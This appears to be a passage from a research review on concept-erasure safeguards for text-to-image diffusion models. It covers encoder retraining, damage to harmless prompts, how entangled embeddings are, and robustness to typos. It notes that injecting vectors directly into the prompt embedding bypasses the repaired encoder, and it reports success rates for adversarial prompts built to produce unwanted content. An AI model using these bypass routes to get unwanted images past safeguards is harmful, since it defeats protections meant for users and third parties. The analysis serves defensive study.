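This confirms that typed prompts depend on the encoder to reach a concept. The denoising network can still produce images in Van Gogh's style, since nobody changed its weights. A program that writes vectors directly into the prompt embedding skips the encoder, so repairing the encoder can't stop it. The test doesn't show that other prompts became more stable, and a prompt for a bicycle could be as easy to disturb as before.

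Ahn and Jung suggest that harmless prompts are partly related to the unwanted concept. Even the harmless prompts they chose as least similar to the unwanted ones had positive cosine similarity with the vector for the concept's name. But positive similarities are normal in CLIP, because its text vectors cluster around an average far from the origin. One would have to subtract that average before measuring similarity to tell whether the prompts and the concept are really related.

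### Distances between harmless prompts

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examined what Distorting Embedding Space does to harmless prompts in version 1.4. They encoded 400 of them with the original encoder and the retrained one, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of prompts under each. The rank correlation between the two sets of 79,800 distances was 0.343, where 1 would mean that the retraining had preserved their order.

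The method includes a loss that holds each harmless prompt near its old vector, but this doesn't protect the distances between prompts. Suppose the vectors for "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 20° apart. If each turns 10° towards the other, both still have a similarity of 0.985 to their old positions, and the loss for each is only 0.015. Yet the two vectors now coincide, so they no longer encode the difference between two dogs and three.

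To measure the overall crowding, Yousaf and colleagues defined the spread of the embeddings as

S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²,

where the zᵢ are the vectors of B prompts, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is their average. The retraining reduced S to 80% of its original value. They also compared each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap was 0.52, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either list, so about two-thirds of the neighbours stayed the same.

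The pictures got worse in ways that the usual measures did not capture. TIFA tests a picture with detailed questions, such as how many dogs it shows or what colour a vase is. The share of correct answers fell from 76.3% to 71.6%, and for food from 84.1% to 71.1%. But FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, and the CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. The finding that LEAF reduces picture quality only slightly also relies on CLIP scores, so a test like TIFA might reveal losses there too.

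Food was also the category where the spread shrank most, to 68%. Across TIFA's categories, the loss of correct answers tended to be larger where less of the original spread remained (a correlation of −0.86) and where fewer neighbours stayed the same (−0.90). The researchers' repair provides somewhat better evidence than these correlations, which cover only eleven categories. They added two terms to the training, one that prevents the spread from shrinking and one that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. TIFA accuracy recovered to 75.4%, and the method blocked the unwanted concept almost as well as before. However, both terms also keep the new encoder closer to the old one in general, so the recovery doesn't prove that preserving the distances themselves caused it.

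Preserving the original neighbourhoods made the unwanted concept easier to produce. In a smaller test, prompts for that concept succeeded 4.3% of the time when the added term only restored the old similarities, and 1.1% when the researchers corrected for the concept's direction. This may be because the similarities between harmless prompts contain traces of the unwanted concept. The evidence is thin, because changing the number of neighbours in the calculation also moved the rate between 1.1% and 4.1%, with no clear pattern.

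### How entangled the concepts are

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured the entanglement more directly. They had a language model list 30 terms for each of seven unwanted categories, along with harmless terms, and encoded all of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder.

If a category occupied a few directions in the embedding space, a repair could delete those directions and leave everything else intact. To count the directions, the researchers used the effective rank,

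exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the share of the terms' total variation that lies along direction j. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and n if n directions share it equally. It was about 22 for each category, out of a possible 29 for 30 terms, and 187 for all 210 terms together. Most terms therefore add a direction of their own. Any varied list of words would probably score high on this measure, so the result doesn't set the unwanted categories apart, but it does mean that deleting a few directions can't remove them.

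The researchers measured how much the main directions of two categories overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two groups of dog breeds, which are more closely related than the other pairs, had an average overlap of 0.076. The average was 0.028 for two unwanted categories and 0.021 for two unrelated harmless ones. Random directions would give about 0.01.

Deleting more directions covers more of the unwanted terms but also affects harmless ones. A simple linear classifier, trained to separate unwanted terms from general harmless ones such as "river" or "apple", recognised 94.5% of new unwanted terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless terms, but 27.0% of terms from related harmless subjects such as fencing, knights, film stunts and first aid. A couple of words appear in both the unwanted and the related harmless lists, but with 150 related terms, this overlap explains very little of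 the 27%.

The two groups are therefore distinct, but the boundary between them runs through neighbouring subjects. When the researchers deleted the main directions of the unwanted terms, related harmless terms lost more of their nearest neighbours than general ones did, and deleting more directions increased the damage. This makes it plausible that moving one concept in the encoder also disturbs others. It doesn't explain the losses in food, which has no obvious connection to the concept Ahn and Jung removed.

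### Larger encoders and other designs

Park and colleagues repeated the deletion with OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, the second encoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and with a T5 encoder. As in the first test, the unwanted terms changed most, the related harmless terms less and the general harmless terms least. With T5, all the terms kept less of their original similarity and fewer of their neighbours.

The experiment suggests that neighbouring concepts share directions in all three encoders. The lower values don't show that T5 is more fragile, because the size of the embedding space and the vocabulary that supplies the neighbours can both affect them. The experiment also doesn't show how far a typing error would move the prompt in any of the encoders, because deleting whole directions is very different from changing a letter.

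In LEAF's tests of CLIP-type encoders under typing errors, larger encoders were not consistently more robust. Before any hardening, ViT-L/14, the encoder of version 1.x, kept 60% of its accuracy on news topics after one harmful character change, while the larger ViT-H/14, the type in version 2.x, kept 53%. But in telling positive reviews from negative ones, ViT-H/14 kept a larger share of its accuracy than ViT-L/14 on all three collections, including 54% against 22% on IMDB film reviews.

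With their original encoders, XL was slightly steadier than version 1.5 in image generation. Changing two characters lowered XL's picture score by 23% and version 1.5's by 27%. XL's two encoders may partly compensate for each other, because the same typing errors have to disrupt both. But the gap in scores is small, and XL's different denoising network could also explain it.

Ahn and Jung separately retrained the two text encoders in FLUX.1, CLIP and T5, and tested the model on public collections of prompts designed to produce unwanted content. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 56.4% to 8.9% according to their detailed results, though their abstract gives 9.5%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell from 78.0% to 0.5%. FLUX.1 therefore still depends heavily on its encoders' output.

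The lower starting rate for FLUX.1 is weak evidence that it is sturdier. The prompts apparently came from searches on older models and may not transfer well, and they aren't small changes to harmless prompts. FLUX.1 may also have seen less of the content these prompts are meant to produce in its training. Martirosyan and Karmanov's masking and noise tests on Stable Diffusion 3 bypassed its text encoders, so they don't measure how well those encoders handle typos.

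Language models might make steadier text encoders, because their training text contains many misspellings and paraphrases. In Tran and Rossetto's image searches, the model that used a large language model as its text encoder was among the most stable. That stability may not carry over to image generation, because a denoising network can still change the picture a lot when a good encoder's output shifts slightly. Liu and colleagues' search for an added vector succeeded almost as often on DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder, as on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In a model that uses both CLIP and T5, one could separate their effects by giving the denoising network CLIP's vectors for a misspelled prompt and T5's for the correct one, then swapping the prompts.
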